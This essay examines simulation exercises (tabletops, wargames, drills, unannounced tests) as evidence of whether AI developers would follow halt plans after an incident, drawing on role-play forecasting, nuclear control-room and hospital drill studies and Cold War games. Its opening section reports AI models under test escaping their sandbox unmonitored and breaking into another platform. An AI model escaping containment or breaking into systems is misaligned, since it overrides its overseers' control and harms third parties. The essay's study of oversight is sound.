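# Simulation exercises as a way to study how organisations respond to AI incidents

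## What a simulation exercise is and what it can show

A simulation exercise is a staged event in which people respond to an invented crisis while others record what they do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when two army officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres as a game. Armed forces adopted the idea first, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations now use it too, mostly to train people and check plans, and sometimes to learn how an organisation behaves under strain.

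Suppose a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has a written plan to halt a training run after a serious incident. An outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, wants to know whether the developer would follow the plan. They can't tell from the plan alone, and it would be better to find out before a serious incident happens.

Plans roughly like this exist. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI committed to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level of capability in one of three areas, such as cybersecurity, until the company had specified matching safeguards. That commitment is triggered by what a model can do, whereas an AI incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm or got past a control meant to prevent harm, whether customers were using it or the developer was still testing it. OpenAI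 had such an incident in July 2026, when models under test got out of their sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The main reason to doubt such a plan is competitive pressure, since a company that slows down while its rivals continue can lose business or strategic advantage. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training. That same month its rival Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has since argued for shared safety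 thresholds so that careful companies don't end up commercially worse off.

The August pause does not fully answer the outsider's question. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. But the break-in had come within weeks of the company's finding that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is very hard for an outsider to separate the effect of the incident from that of the threshold, but the organisers of an exercise can stage either one without the other.

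### Why a plan is weak evidence of conduct

A written plan is a stated estimate, meaning an account of what people say would happen or what they say they would do. Forecasts, survey answers and public commitments are also stated estimates. People can give any of these sincerely and still wrongly predict their own behaviour.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This chain of authority is clear on paper, but an incident might happen at three in the morning, when the advisory group is asleep or travelling. The engineer who could stop the run would then have to decide whether to wait for the group, with perhaps twenty minutes and only some of the facts. A survey respondent considering the same decision would not be under that time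 pressure.

Sometimes responders never get the facts they need. A rule that starts "if the model does X" doesn't help them if they can't see the model doing X. For example, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Handovers between departments or agencies can fail for more mundane reasons. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, described a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally. It had expected the help to arrive without a request, and no one at the agency would have listed this problem in a questionnaire. Written plans can also miss moves by other parties, because a plan's author writes only one side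 of the exchange. A rival might bring forward a launch, or a minister might telephone. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) notes that players often find the game cannot continue until they make decisions nobody had anticipated.

An organisation can also change its stated commitments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. Revising a document that dates mostly from 2023 is not sinister, but outsiders should put limited weight on a commitment that the organisation can rewrite just as it starts to apply.

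### What people do in each form

Practitioners use the names of exercises loosely, so it helps to look instead at what the participants physically do. The running example here is an alert that a model in training has opened a connection to the internet.

In a **tabletop exercise**, a facilitator reads out the alert to managers in a room, and they discuss whom they would call and whether they would stop the run. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) limits tabletops to discussion, so nobody touches a machine. *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, distinguishes a basic tabletop, in which the scenario stays fixed, from a more advanced one, in which the facilitator hands out new messages that change the scenario and works the players' decisions into what follows.

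In a **wargame**, two or more sides make decisions that affect one another. For example, one team runs the company with the alert and another runs a rival. If the first team halts its training run, the second may rush out a product, and the first has to deal with the consequences in the next round. The term has no single accepted definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition centres on the players' decisions, which both shape events and respond to them. NATO's definition adds friction, meaning obstacles that the game's mechanics put in the players' way.

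In a **drill**, the engineer on duty opens the procedure for stopping a run and carries it out. Drills usually check one function in one organisation against a fixed standard, according to the US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The doctrine also describes larger exercises. In a functional exercise, staff do their jobs in real time but only pretend to move equipment and crews, while in a full-scale exercise they actually move them.

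In an **unannounced test on live systems**, someone sets off an alert on equipment the company uses every day without warning the duty staff. Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for checks on systems, such as cutting the power to a machine, and want these done on operational equipment where feasible. An unannounced test also checks people, because someone has to notice the alert.

An unannounced test gets closest to real conduct, but only on part of what an outsider wants to know. It can show whether the stop procedure works and how fast, though it is unlikely to show whether executives would order a halt, because few boards would let a fake emergency stop their most expensive training run. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. This is a sensible check on containment, but it also doesn't test what managers would do if containment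 failed.

A tabletop exercise is hard to classify because, like a survey, it collects statements. Rubel reports that insiders call a discussion presented as a game a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table", and argues that an event whose only data are the participants' remarks is not truly a wargame. That seems right about the data, but it slightly underrates the tabletop. In a tabletop, two vice-presidents can discover in front of their colleagues that each thought the other had the authority to stop the run, which a questionnaire can't capture. However, nobody actually stops anything during the exercise. A tabletop therefore falls between a survey and a drill, and researchers have run experiments to test how much is gained by moving from the first towards the second.

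### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the outsider persuades the developer to take part in a one-day wargame. The exercise begins with a question, in this case whether the company would halt its largest run after an escape if a rival were a month behind. Many organisers skip this step. Billy Hurley, a reporter for IT Brew, interviewed people who run exercises for companies. One of them, Howard Foard of Booz Allen, starts by asking clients why they want an exercise. Another, the security researcher Brian Donohue, thinks most people who run a tabletop exercise without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The question also determines what to record on the day, which here would be the time between alert and halt, who gave the order, and whether anyone mentioned the rival.

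The scenario comes next. It needs to include the cost of the run, the state of the evidence and the rival's launch date, but probably not the model's architecture. Rubel's rule is to include as much realism as possible while leaving out anything not clearly linked to the purpose, because clutter can hide what is being studied.

The organisers then choose the players, ideally the people who would make the decision in reality. If a chief executive sends a deputy, part of the exercise becomes a stated estimate again, because the deputy has to guess what the chief executive would do. Other staff sit in a side room, called the simulation cell, and play everyone who isn't there, such as customers, journalists and the regulator.

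The organisers write the injects in advance. An inject is a piece of new information that forces a decision. Under HSEEP, each one goes on a master list with its time, sender, recipient, message and the response the planners expect. For example, at 09:00 the monitoring team reports odd traffic, at 09:20 a cloud provider calls to complain, and at 09:40 the rival moves its launch to next week. A consultant who runs exercises for energy companies told Hurley that her injects go as far as "the CIO got stuck in an elevator". An inject like this shows who decides when the usual person can't.

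Players in a simulation exercise have to commit to a decision. If they say "We would consider pausing", as they might in a survey, a good facilitator keeps pushing until they make a decision, such as an order to halt with a name and a time on it.

Someone must then work out what the decision leads to, a step called adjudication. Rubel separates games that run strictly on rules, tables and dice from games in which umpires judge the results. Umpires in the second kind sometimes pick the situation that the sponsor's objectives require and then decide what must have happened to produce it. He thinks such games can still expose defects in a plan, but can't show who would win. A game about AI companies would almost certainly need umpires, because no one has a reliable table for how many customers a company would lose during a two-week halt. The umpires would have to guess how much the rival gains,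 and their guess would become part of the pressure on the players in the next round.

In the debrief after the exercise, the players explain, while they still remember, what they knew at each point and why they acted. The organisers use the debrief and the observers' notes to write the after-action report, which under HSEEP covers strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. An outsider needs more than this report to understand what happened. Rubel wants the analyst to trace each event back to the player decisions and umpire rulings that produced it. For example, the meaning of "The company halted at 11:10" depends on whether the rival was still training or an umpire had just announced that the rival had halted too.

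### Training staff, testing a plan, producing evidence

Organisations run exercises to train staff, to test a plan, or to produce research evidence, and almost any exercise will do a bit of each. But Francis McHugh, writing about naval wargames in 1966, found that in practice it was better to design a game either to give players experience in making decisions or to provide information for decision-makers. The UK Ministry of Defence still repeats this advice.

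Some features that make exercises good for training can make them worse for research. When a key player fails to do what the planners expected, HSEEP lets the controllers send a "contingency inject", an extra message that gives the player another chance. This is excellent for training, since staff get to practise the step they were about to miss, but it seriously damages the evidence for research by hiding the missed step, which was the finding. Facilitators of tabletops also remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which helps people speak freely but removes the blame that would weigh on them in a real crisis.

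Testing a plan has a different bias. Evaluators compare what people do with what the plan requires, so they are likely to notice a missed step but unlikely to notice that the plan addresses the wrong crisis. Success in such a test also tends to please the sponsor. Rubel observes that there is little incentive to criticise a game in which an organisation has invested heavily, which is a reason for caution when a company reports on its own exercise.

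Researchers need to run the same scenario many times with new players who don't know what is coming, which trainers would find tedious. Most wargames run once. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run can teach false lessons, and that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible without showing that it is probable. If the developer halts in the outsider's one-day game, the outsider learns that a halt is possible but not how likely it is. Some findings don't need repeated runs, though. The state agency learned how to ask for federal help, and more games would not have made that fact about procedure any more reliable.

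### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference in results can be attributed to the factor that was supposed to cause it. The US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 lacked it. One side made very fast decisions and won decisively, and the game was judged to have shown the value of networked computers in speeding up command. Rubel points out that the game's directors had pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide quickly and aggressively. Because the group complied, the victory was not evidence of the network's value.

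External validity is how far behaviour in an exercise carries over to real organisations in real crises. In Cold War games, players on the American side kept losing their amphibious groups because they left them in exposed positions. Rubel attributes this to the fact that no lives were at stake, no subordinate commander was there to object, and players did not have to plan for anything after the last move. The same lack of real consequences could make players in an AI exercise more cautious. A pretend halt loses no revenue or customers, so players may order one more readily than they would if they faced a real launch date.

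## Three tests of exercises against stated estimates

An exercise is worth running only if an outsider learns more from it than from asking people. To check this, a researcher needs a stated estimate and an exercise about the same event, and ideally a record of what really happened. That record is usually missing. For example, researchers who compared a nuclear wargame with a survey could not check either against a real nuclear war. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, a US business school, avoided this problem by using real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. Theirs are the only studies here that compare an exercise with real outcomes. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, analysts predicted how nuclear control-room crews would fail, and the crews' performance in a simulator stood in for a real accident. In New York, health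 officials sent people posing as patients into working emergency departments to see whether staff followed their protocols.

### Playing out real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each, the material described the situation before the decision and each person's role, with most of the names changed, and listed possible decisions, including the real one. Some participants, mainly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this unaided judgement, and it is the simplest form of stated estimate. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, made predictions from the same material. Other participants, again mainly students, acted out the conflict.

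In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, for example, each group had two players as managers, two as union negotiators and one as a mediator. The two sides arranged their own first meeting and could talk privately. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule that imitated a new employment law. At the end, the players marked the decision on the list that matched their own, and Green counted it as a forecast. In 18 of 22 groups, the forecast matched the settlement that the real nurses and managers had reached. The exercise is a small wargame, since each side's decisions affect the other, but it needs no umpire because the players decide the outcome by agreement.

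Averaged over the six conflicts, 28% of the unaided forecasts, 37% of the game theorists' and 64% of the role-players' were correct. Picking from the lists at random would have scored 27%. Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had tried to predict. He also left out one of the original six, a drug company's dispute with its consumers, because only the company's side had taken part in the role-play. The combined percentages of correct forecasts were as follows.

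| Conflict | Chance | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players against team owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover battle for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's argument over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
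| Employee's grievance over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players forecast more accurately than the other groups in every conflict, but they were still wrong in almost four forecasts out of ten, and with the Dutch artists they were wrong far more often than right. Repeating the exercise helped a lot. When Green took the most common result among the groups that played each conflict, it was correct for seven of the eight, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct for three. He had earlier estimated that ten role-plays take about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of them for writing the description, so repeating a role-play adds little time.

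This ranking differs from the one people expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and professional conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. The median guess was 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided novices.

Role-playing may help because it makes people consider the other side's point of view, which they could also do alone. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this on nine conflicts by asking people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year students of organisational behaviour 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups that played the roles against each other were right 60% of the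 time. Imagining the other side therefore added very little, and most of the gain seems to come from facing another person who responds. This matters to an outsider who wants to know what an AI developer would do with a rival close behind, because a survey would ask the developer's executives to do the same kind of imagining.

The results are also mildly reassuring about external validity. The students had no jobs or money at stake, and few had any experience of the roles. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises organisers to choose players somewhat similar to the people they represent, but Green found little sign that casting made a difference. For the steel company, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" in eight groups and assigned roles without regard to talent in nine others, and each set produced five correct forecasts. Assuming the same for an AI incident would be risky,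 because most students have some idea of how people behave in a pay dispute but much less idea of what a chief executive would do about a model that had escaped its sandbox.

A company may also refuse to believe the result of its own exercise. In 1999, when the New Zealand government was splitting the state electricity generator into three, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the generating companies to predict how the new market would behave. The players' behaviour conflicted so strongly with the executives' beliefs about the market that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is only one manager's recollection. Of all the cases in these studies, though, the Contact Energy exercise is the closest to a company rehearsing its rivals'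 next moves.

### How far to trust the role-play results

The studies had more than a thousand participants but covered only eight or nine conflicts, which limits how far their findings generalise. Luck is an unlikely explanation for role-players beating game theorists in all eight conflicts, because that would happen only about once in 256 times if the two groups were equally good. But those eight conflicts may not resemble the ones an outsider would care about.

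Selection is a more serious worry, because people write up conflicts that ended surprisingly, and surprising endings make unaided judgement look bad. In the table, novices did worse than random picking on the artists, the football players and the appliance maker, which may be a sign of this. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, looked for such a bias in the original six conflicts and found that role-playing removed about half of the errors of unaided judgement in both the three easiest conflicts (48%) and the three hardest (50%). This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers had already selected all six conflicts, so the result provides little evidence about the unsurprising ones that nobody wrote up.

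Hindsight could also have influenced the materials. Green acknowledges that the lists of possible decisions were written after the conflicts had ended, except for those on the football players' and nurses' disputes. An author who knows the outcome might unintentionally write a list or a role that steers players towards it. However, every group worked from the same material, so any hint in it should have helped the unaided judges too. Role-players also outscored novices on the two conflicts with earlier lists, by 60% to 13% on the football dispute and 82% to 64% on the nurses' dispute.

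Green did his own scoring, and some of it involved judgement. For example, one option on the appliance maker's list covered two of the others. He first counted it as correct and later as half correct, which lowered the game theorists' score for that conflict from 31% to 23%. To check whether such choices mattered, he had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from zero to ten. The raters agreed only modestly, and for three of the eight conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Role-players' forecasts still averaged 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' and 4.1 for random picking, so the rough scoring doesn't seem to explain why the role-players did better.

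A few of the role-play forecasts were really stated estimates. When a group ran out of time, its members recorded the decision they thought they would have reached. In the nurses' dispute, two groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. After 90 minutes of arguing in role, neither group had agreed on anything. Green then asked them what would have happened, and both groups predicted the correct settlement.

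The game theorists may have been a weak comparison group. Green wrote to 558 people and received usable work from 21, who spent roughly 40 minutes on each conflict. There is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. When economics students rated their explanations for signs of applied game theory, the average was 2.2 out of ten. The studies therefore reveal little about game theory itself, but they do show what an outsider can expect from writing to experts for an opinion, which is what most outsiders would do instead of running an exercise. The more experienced game theorists were no more accurate than the others.

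Leaving out the drug company conflict also made role-playing look better, since it was the only conflict in which the game theorists did better, by 84% to 76%. Without it, the game theorists' average in the original study falls from 37% to 28%. Armstrong had a reason to exclude it, having suggested before the study that role-playing works best when the parties interact, but he did so after seeing the results. The conflict is relevant to AI developers because a board that decides whether to halt a training run without a rival or regulator taking part looks more like the drug company than like the nurses. The omission weakens the claim that role-playing beats expert theory, but even in the drug company conflict role-players were right more than twice as often as unaided judges, who scored 34%.

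Armstrong was not a neutral referee, because he and his colleagues had collected much of the data. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong discloses this. He considers whether participants might have acted as the experimenters expected, and cites earlier research that found little evidence that participants do this. But he accepts that bias could have arisen for other reasons, and he asks someone who favours game theory to repeat the work. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, makes the same request. Other researchers have since compared ways of forecasting the success of megaprojects and the effects of special events, but an independent repeat of the conflict experiments is hard to find. The figure of about 60% is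 best treated as the finding of one small group of researchers, who extended it to new conflicts themselves.

Even a modest hit rate can be useful as a warning. Armstrong had taken part in a study of a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% from unaided judges and 42% from role-playing. The parties did cancel it. Neither method made cancellation the most likely outcome, but the higher estimate would have given a manager good reason to prepare for it. Similarly, if four out of ten role-played boards kept training an AI model after an incident, a regulator would want to know, even if the most common result was a halt.

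### Predicting how control-room crews fail

Because nuclear regulators can't wait for accidents to learn how operators behave in them, they rely on human reliability analysis (HRA). An analyst studies an emergency and the crew's procedures, then estimates how likely the crew is to fail at each required action, and why. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared these stated estimates with what crews did in the control-room simulator at Halden.

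Fourteen crews of licensed operators faced two kinds of emergency, each in two versions. In a steam generator tube rupture, a broken tube lets radioactive water from the reactor circuit leak into the steam circuit, and the crew must identify and isolate the damaged generator. In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators lose the water that carries away the reactor's heat, so the crew must restore the supply or cool the reactor another way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a phase that covered nine crew actions in the tube rupture. A later phase covered four in the loss of feedwater. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, counts 13 human reliability analysis (HRA) entries from the analysts.

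The analysts made their predictions without knowing how the crews had performed, the Halden staff collected and interpreted the simulator data, and an independent group of experts compared the two. This separation was a clear improvement on the role-play studies, in which a researcher with a hypothesis also decided which answers were correct. The study was also a harder test than HRA had usually faced. Earlier benchmarks had tended to compare methods with one another, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because analysts trained in similar ways can all make the same mistake.

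The assessors compared the predicted reasons for failure as well as the predicted probabilities. The reasons mattered partly because failures can be rare. An action that goes wrong once in a hundred attempts would probably not go wrong with any of 14 crews. An analyst can also get a probability right for the wrong reason, for example by expecting operators to misread a gauge when the real difficulty is that the procedure takes too long. The NRC's volume on the loss of feedwater lists strengths and limitations for each method, and others that apply to HRA in general, so the predictions' weaknesses did not all come from one bad method.

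Researchers ran a follow-up study in the United States to confirm and expand on these findings (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*). Several of them had also worked on the original study, so the follow-up, like Green's extra conflicts, is only partly an independent check.

The study tests whether specialists can predict what crews will do in the Halden simulator. It doesn't show that crews act the same way in a real accident. Because the study scores predictions against simulator results, an analyst who correctly predicted panic in a damaged plant would have scored badly if crews are calmer in the simulator. Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which they may not on a quiet night shift. Still, the specialists' limited ability to predict the results is a reason to run the exercise instead of relying on a forecast.

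An AI developer could easily record estimates before an exercise in the same way. Its safety staff would write down who they expect to order a halt, how long it will take and what is likely to delay it. Someone outside the team would then compare those notes with what the players did. Without the notes, people might remember a surprising result as one they had expected.

### Fake patients in New York emergency departments

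When a patient arrives who may have measles, emergency staff are supposed to ask about symptoms and recent travel, give the patient a mask, move them to isolation, clean their own hands and wear protective equipment. Between December 2015 and May 2016, the New York City health department and the CDC, the US public health agency, tested whether staff did this. Foote, Styles and Quinn describe how "mystery patients" arrived unannounced with symptoms and a travel history that suggested either measles or MERS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. Evaluators timed the staff's response. The 95 drills took place in 49 emergency departments; 53 simulated measles and 42 simulated MERS.

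Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the drills. The median time from entry was 1.5 minutes to masking and 8.5 minutes to isolation, according to Medical Xpress' *Drills assess ER response to communicable disease* (2017). So staff usually masked the patient quickly, and the delay came in isolating them.

Passing depended on staff recognising the patient as a high infection risk, NEJM Journal Watch explains, though evaluators also tracked measures such as hand hygiene and protective equipment. Healio's *Fake patients test NYC emergency preparedness for measles, MERS* (2017) reports that staff were poor at following some of these steps, including hand hygiene. A department could therefore pass without following the whole protocol and leave its own staff exposed to infection, which neither the protocol nor the pass rate would show on its own.

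*Mystery drills reveal ER care standard* reports that 39% of hospitals, or about 19, failed at least one drill by keeping the patient waiting too long. The 78% pass rate implies only about 21 failed drills in total, so most of the failures must have happened at different hospitals. The average hospital had about two drills, and if every hospital had the same 22% chance of failing each one, about 39% would fail at least once, which matches the reported figure. This rough calculation can't rule out real differences between hospitals, but it suggests that a lot depended on who was at the desk that day, and that a single pass was a poor guide to how a hospital would do next time.

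Of all these studies, the drills come closest to observing ordinary conduct. The staff had no reason to think they were in an exercise, so they weren't performing for an observer or guessing what they would do. However, the drills compare conduct with a written rule, and nobody recorded what the staff or their managers would have predicted beforehand. The drills also can't show whether a tabletop exercise would have revealed the same gaps for less money, or how a department would cope with an outbreak, when many such patients might arrive at once and some of the staff might be ill. The method is at least practical enough to use repeatedly. City of New York's *Infectious Disease Readiness* lists studies of similar drills for Ebola in 2014 and 2015 and at community health centres in 2015 and 2016.

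At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the front-desk nurse is the engineer on duty who has to recognise that an alert is serious. Emergency staff assess new patients every day, and they still failed to mask and isolate about one in five of the mystery patients. An engineer, by contrast, may never have had to stop a training run. An outsider testing this step would need the developer to stage several alerts, on different shifts, before concluding much from a pass.

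## Nuclear crisis games from the 1960s to controlled experiments

Nobody can stage a convincing nuclear alert for a president, and there is no record of a war between nuclear superpowers to check forecasts against. American officials have therefore relied on political-military games, a kind of wargame in which teams play governments and use diplomacy as well as force. Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* places these games in the Cold War, when planners wanted to know how to fight a limited war that might turn nuclear. By convention, a Blue team plays the United States, a Red team plays its opponents, and a group called Control adjudicates.

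Organisers usually ran each nuclear crisis game once, with senior officials. More recently, researchers have built simpler games and run them hundreds of times with almost anyone willing to play. Outsiders studying AI developers have a similar choice between a few runs with real executives and many runs with other people.

### SIGMA II-64

In the early 1960s the United States had to decide how far to go in defending South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA, a series of games on the conflict. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, according to Schneider and Ganz (2024) in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*.

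SIGMA II-64 took place at the Pentagon in September 1964, a month after naval clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin had given President Lyndon Johnson grounds to widen the war. Many of the players would have advised the president in a real crisis. Blue included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman General Earle Wheeler, Air Force chief General Curtis LeMay and CIA director John McCone. On Red, a deputy director of the CIA argued for China's interests and Pentagon official Harry Rowen played North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. The main question was whether bombing North Vietnam would weaken its support for the insurgency.

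Play began on an imagined 12 April 1965. Blue called for partial mobilisation, sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, and moved two aircraft carrier groups into the area. Its Pacific commander asked for permission to use tactical nuclear weapons in extreme cases, and his superiors refused. Red avoided a direct fight and instead worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government, shelled airfields that the Americans were using, and publicised the horror of the air raids. Blue bombed harder, and Control credited it with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list.

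In the next session Blue mined Haiphong harbour and hit bridges, airfields and the North's only machine-tool plant, but North Vietnamese soldiers kept moving south. A real coup attempt in South Vietnam interrupted Bundy's part in the game. By the end, Blue had struck targets in China, faced a Chinese division in Laos and was planning amphibious landings in North Vietnam. Its members disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons against China.

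The game suggested that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up, and might strengthen its will to fight. The country relied mostly on farming and imported much of its technology, so destroying its few factories had limited effect. The game also suggested that finding enough American troops would require a state of national emergency, which would reduce the president's support at home.

Two players, McCone and the under secretary of state, George Ball, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air strikes when a recent wargame had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But Schneider and Ganz write that LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they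 put human emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage.

Control let Blue destroy every target on the list, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about airpower. The real disagreement was about how North Vietnam's leaders would react to the destruction, and Control had no data that could settle it. LeMay could more fairly have objected that the game had not really tested his plan, because he wanted 16 days of overwhelming attacks on 96 targets and Blue had increased the pressure in steps.

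It is unclear whether the president saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went beyond McNamara. But Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Robert Johnson, a former State Department official who led a study of the same question, thought the president had probably read the findings of the study and its wargame. The two accounts may concern different games. Kempster describes Wheeler as leading the North Vietnamese team while he was the Army's chief of staff, but by September 1964 he had a different job and was playing for Blue. Johnson's game may have been SIGMA I-64, played that April. It had three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964).

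The officials who set the findings aside had some reason to do so. Johnson's own committee could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory, and he recalled that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative". A wargame that shows a plan failing does little to change the decision if leaders expect every other option to be worse. Executives at an AI company could react in the same way to an exercise in which their safeguards failed.

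### Why the match with Vietnam is weak proof of foresight

In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a gradually escalating bombing campaign of the kind that had failed in the game. According to an event page from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the SIGMA games accurately predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang, the need for up to 500,000 American troops, and strong opposition at home.

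The dates are the most striking of these matches but the weakest evidence for wargaming. In the SIGMA II-64 scenario, the president sent Marines, ordered a permanent base at Da Nang and expanded the bombing on 26 February 1965. The real Marines landed on 8 March. The game's well-informed organisers wrote these events into the scenario before the first move, so the close guess was theirs and did not result from any player's decision.

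Blue's moves don't provide much independent evidence either. They closely followed the government's existing contingency plans, and several Blue players went on to help run the real war. This is encouraging for external validity, because officials seem to have acted in the game much as they later acted in office. But an outsider with access to those plans could have predicted Blue's opening moves without a game.

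The prediction that bombing would fail is more valuable, because it contradicted the policy the government later adopted. However, it was a guess about how North Vietnam's leaders would behave, made by Americans playing their part. The guess was right, but Robert Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work, so SIGMA doesn't show that a wargame can reveal something careful analysts miss. It may still have been useful by making an existing doubt more vivid.

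People less often mention the parts of the game that did not match later events. The United States never launched the air strikes on China that ended SIGMA II-64, or made the amphibious landings that Blue was planning. The Joint War Games Agency ran four or five games a year on various subjects, so it would not be surprising if at least one resembled later events.

Schneider and Ganz's best counterargument is that the SIGMA games kept reaching similar conclusions despite changes in players, rules and scenarios. As early as 1962, the Red team said it meant to win even if this took years, while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. This consistency makes a fluke less likely, but one agency ran the whole series. The players in the 1966 and 1967 games also already knew how the bombing was going, so only the games up to 1964 can count as forecasts of it. Schneider cautioned an audience at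 the Hoover Institution against judging a game by whether it predicted the future.

### Proud Prophet

A much larger game in 1983, Proud Prophet, ended in general nuclear war, as people involved remember it. The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but with heavy deletions and without the findings. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, the account of what happened rests mainly on a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game; a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create it; and a newspaper article by William Langewiesche.

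In these accounts, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, secretly made Blue's final decisions through a stand-in, and the economist Thomas Schelling directed Control. The Soviet side began with a biological attack on the West German capital. When Soviet and allied troops started to break through in Europe, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery, and the Soviet side replied in kind. Both sides then hit ports and bridges, followed by military bases on Soviet territory and elsewhere. Weinberger then ordered an all-out strike, and the imagined war killed half a billion people.

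The released report does draw one lesson, that a signal can seem simple and clear to the side sending it and still be hard for the other side to understand. Jones goes further and argues that the Soviet side's massive retaliation showed that US participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But the game can show only that one group of Americans misread another, because the Soviet team consisted of Americans working from Soviet plans as US experts understood them.

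Proud Prophet is more convincing as a test of a plan. Blue followed NATO's existing doctrine, and each step the doctrine allowed led to a worse one. Bracken reports that Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, afterwards discarded ideas such as using nuclear weapons early. If so, the game had more influence than SIGMA II-64. Leaders do not necessarily learn more when they make the decisions themselves, since Bundy and LeMay had also been players and rejected what their game suggested.

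### Searching the archives for restraint

A researcher can avoid relying on a single dramatic game by studying many together. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly used archived games with elite American players to study their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. These games are an attractive source because some of the players were close to real decisions, and they were making choices in a game rather than predicting their own restraint in a questionnaire.

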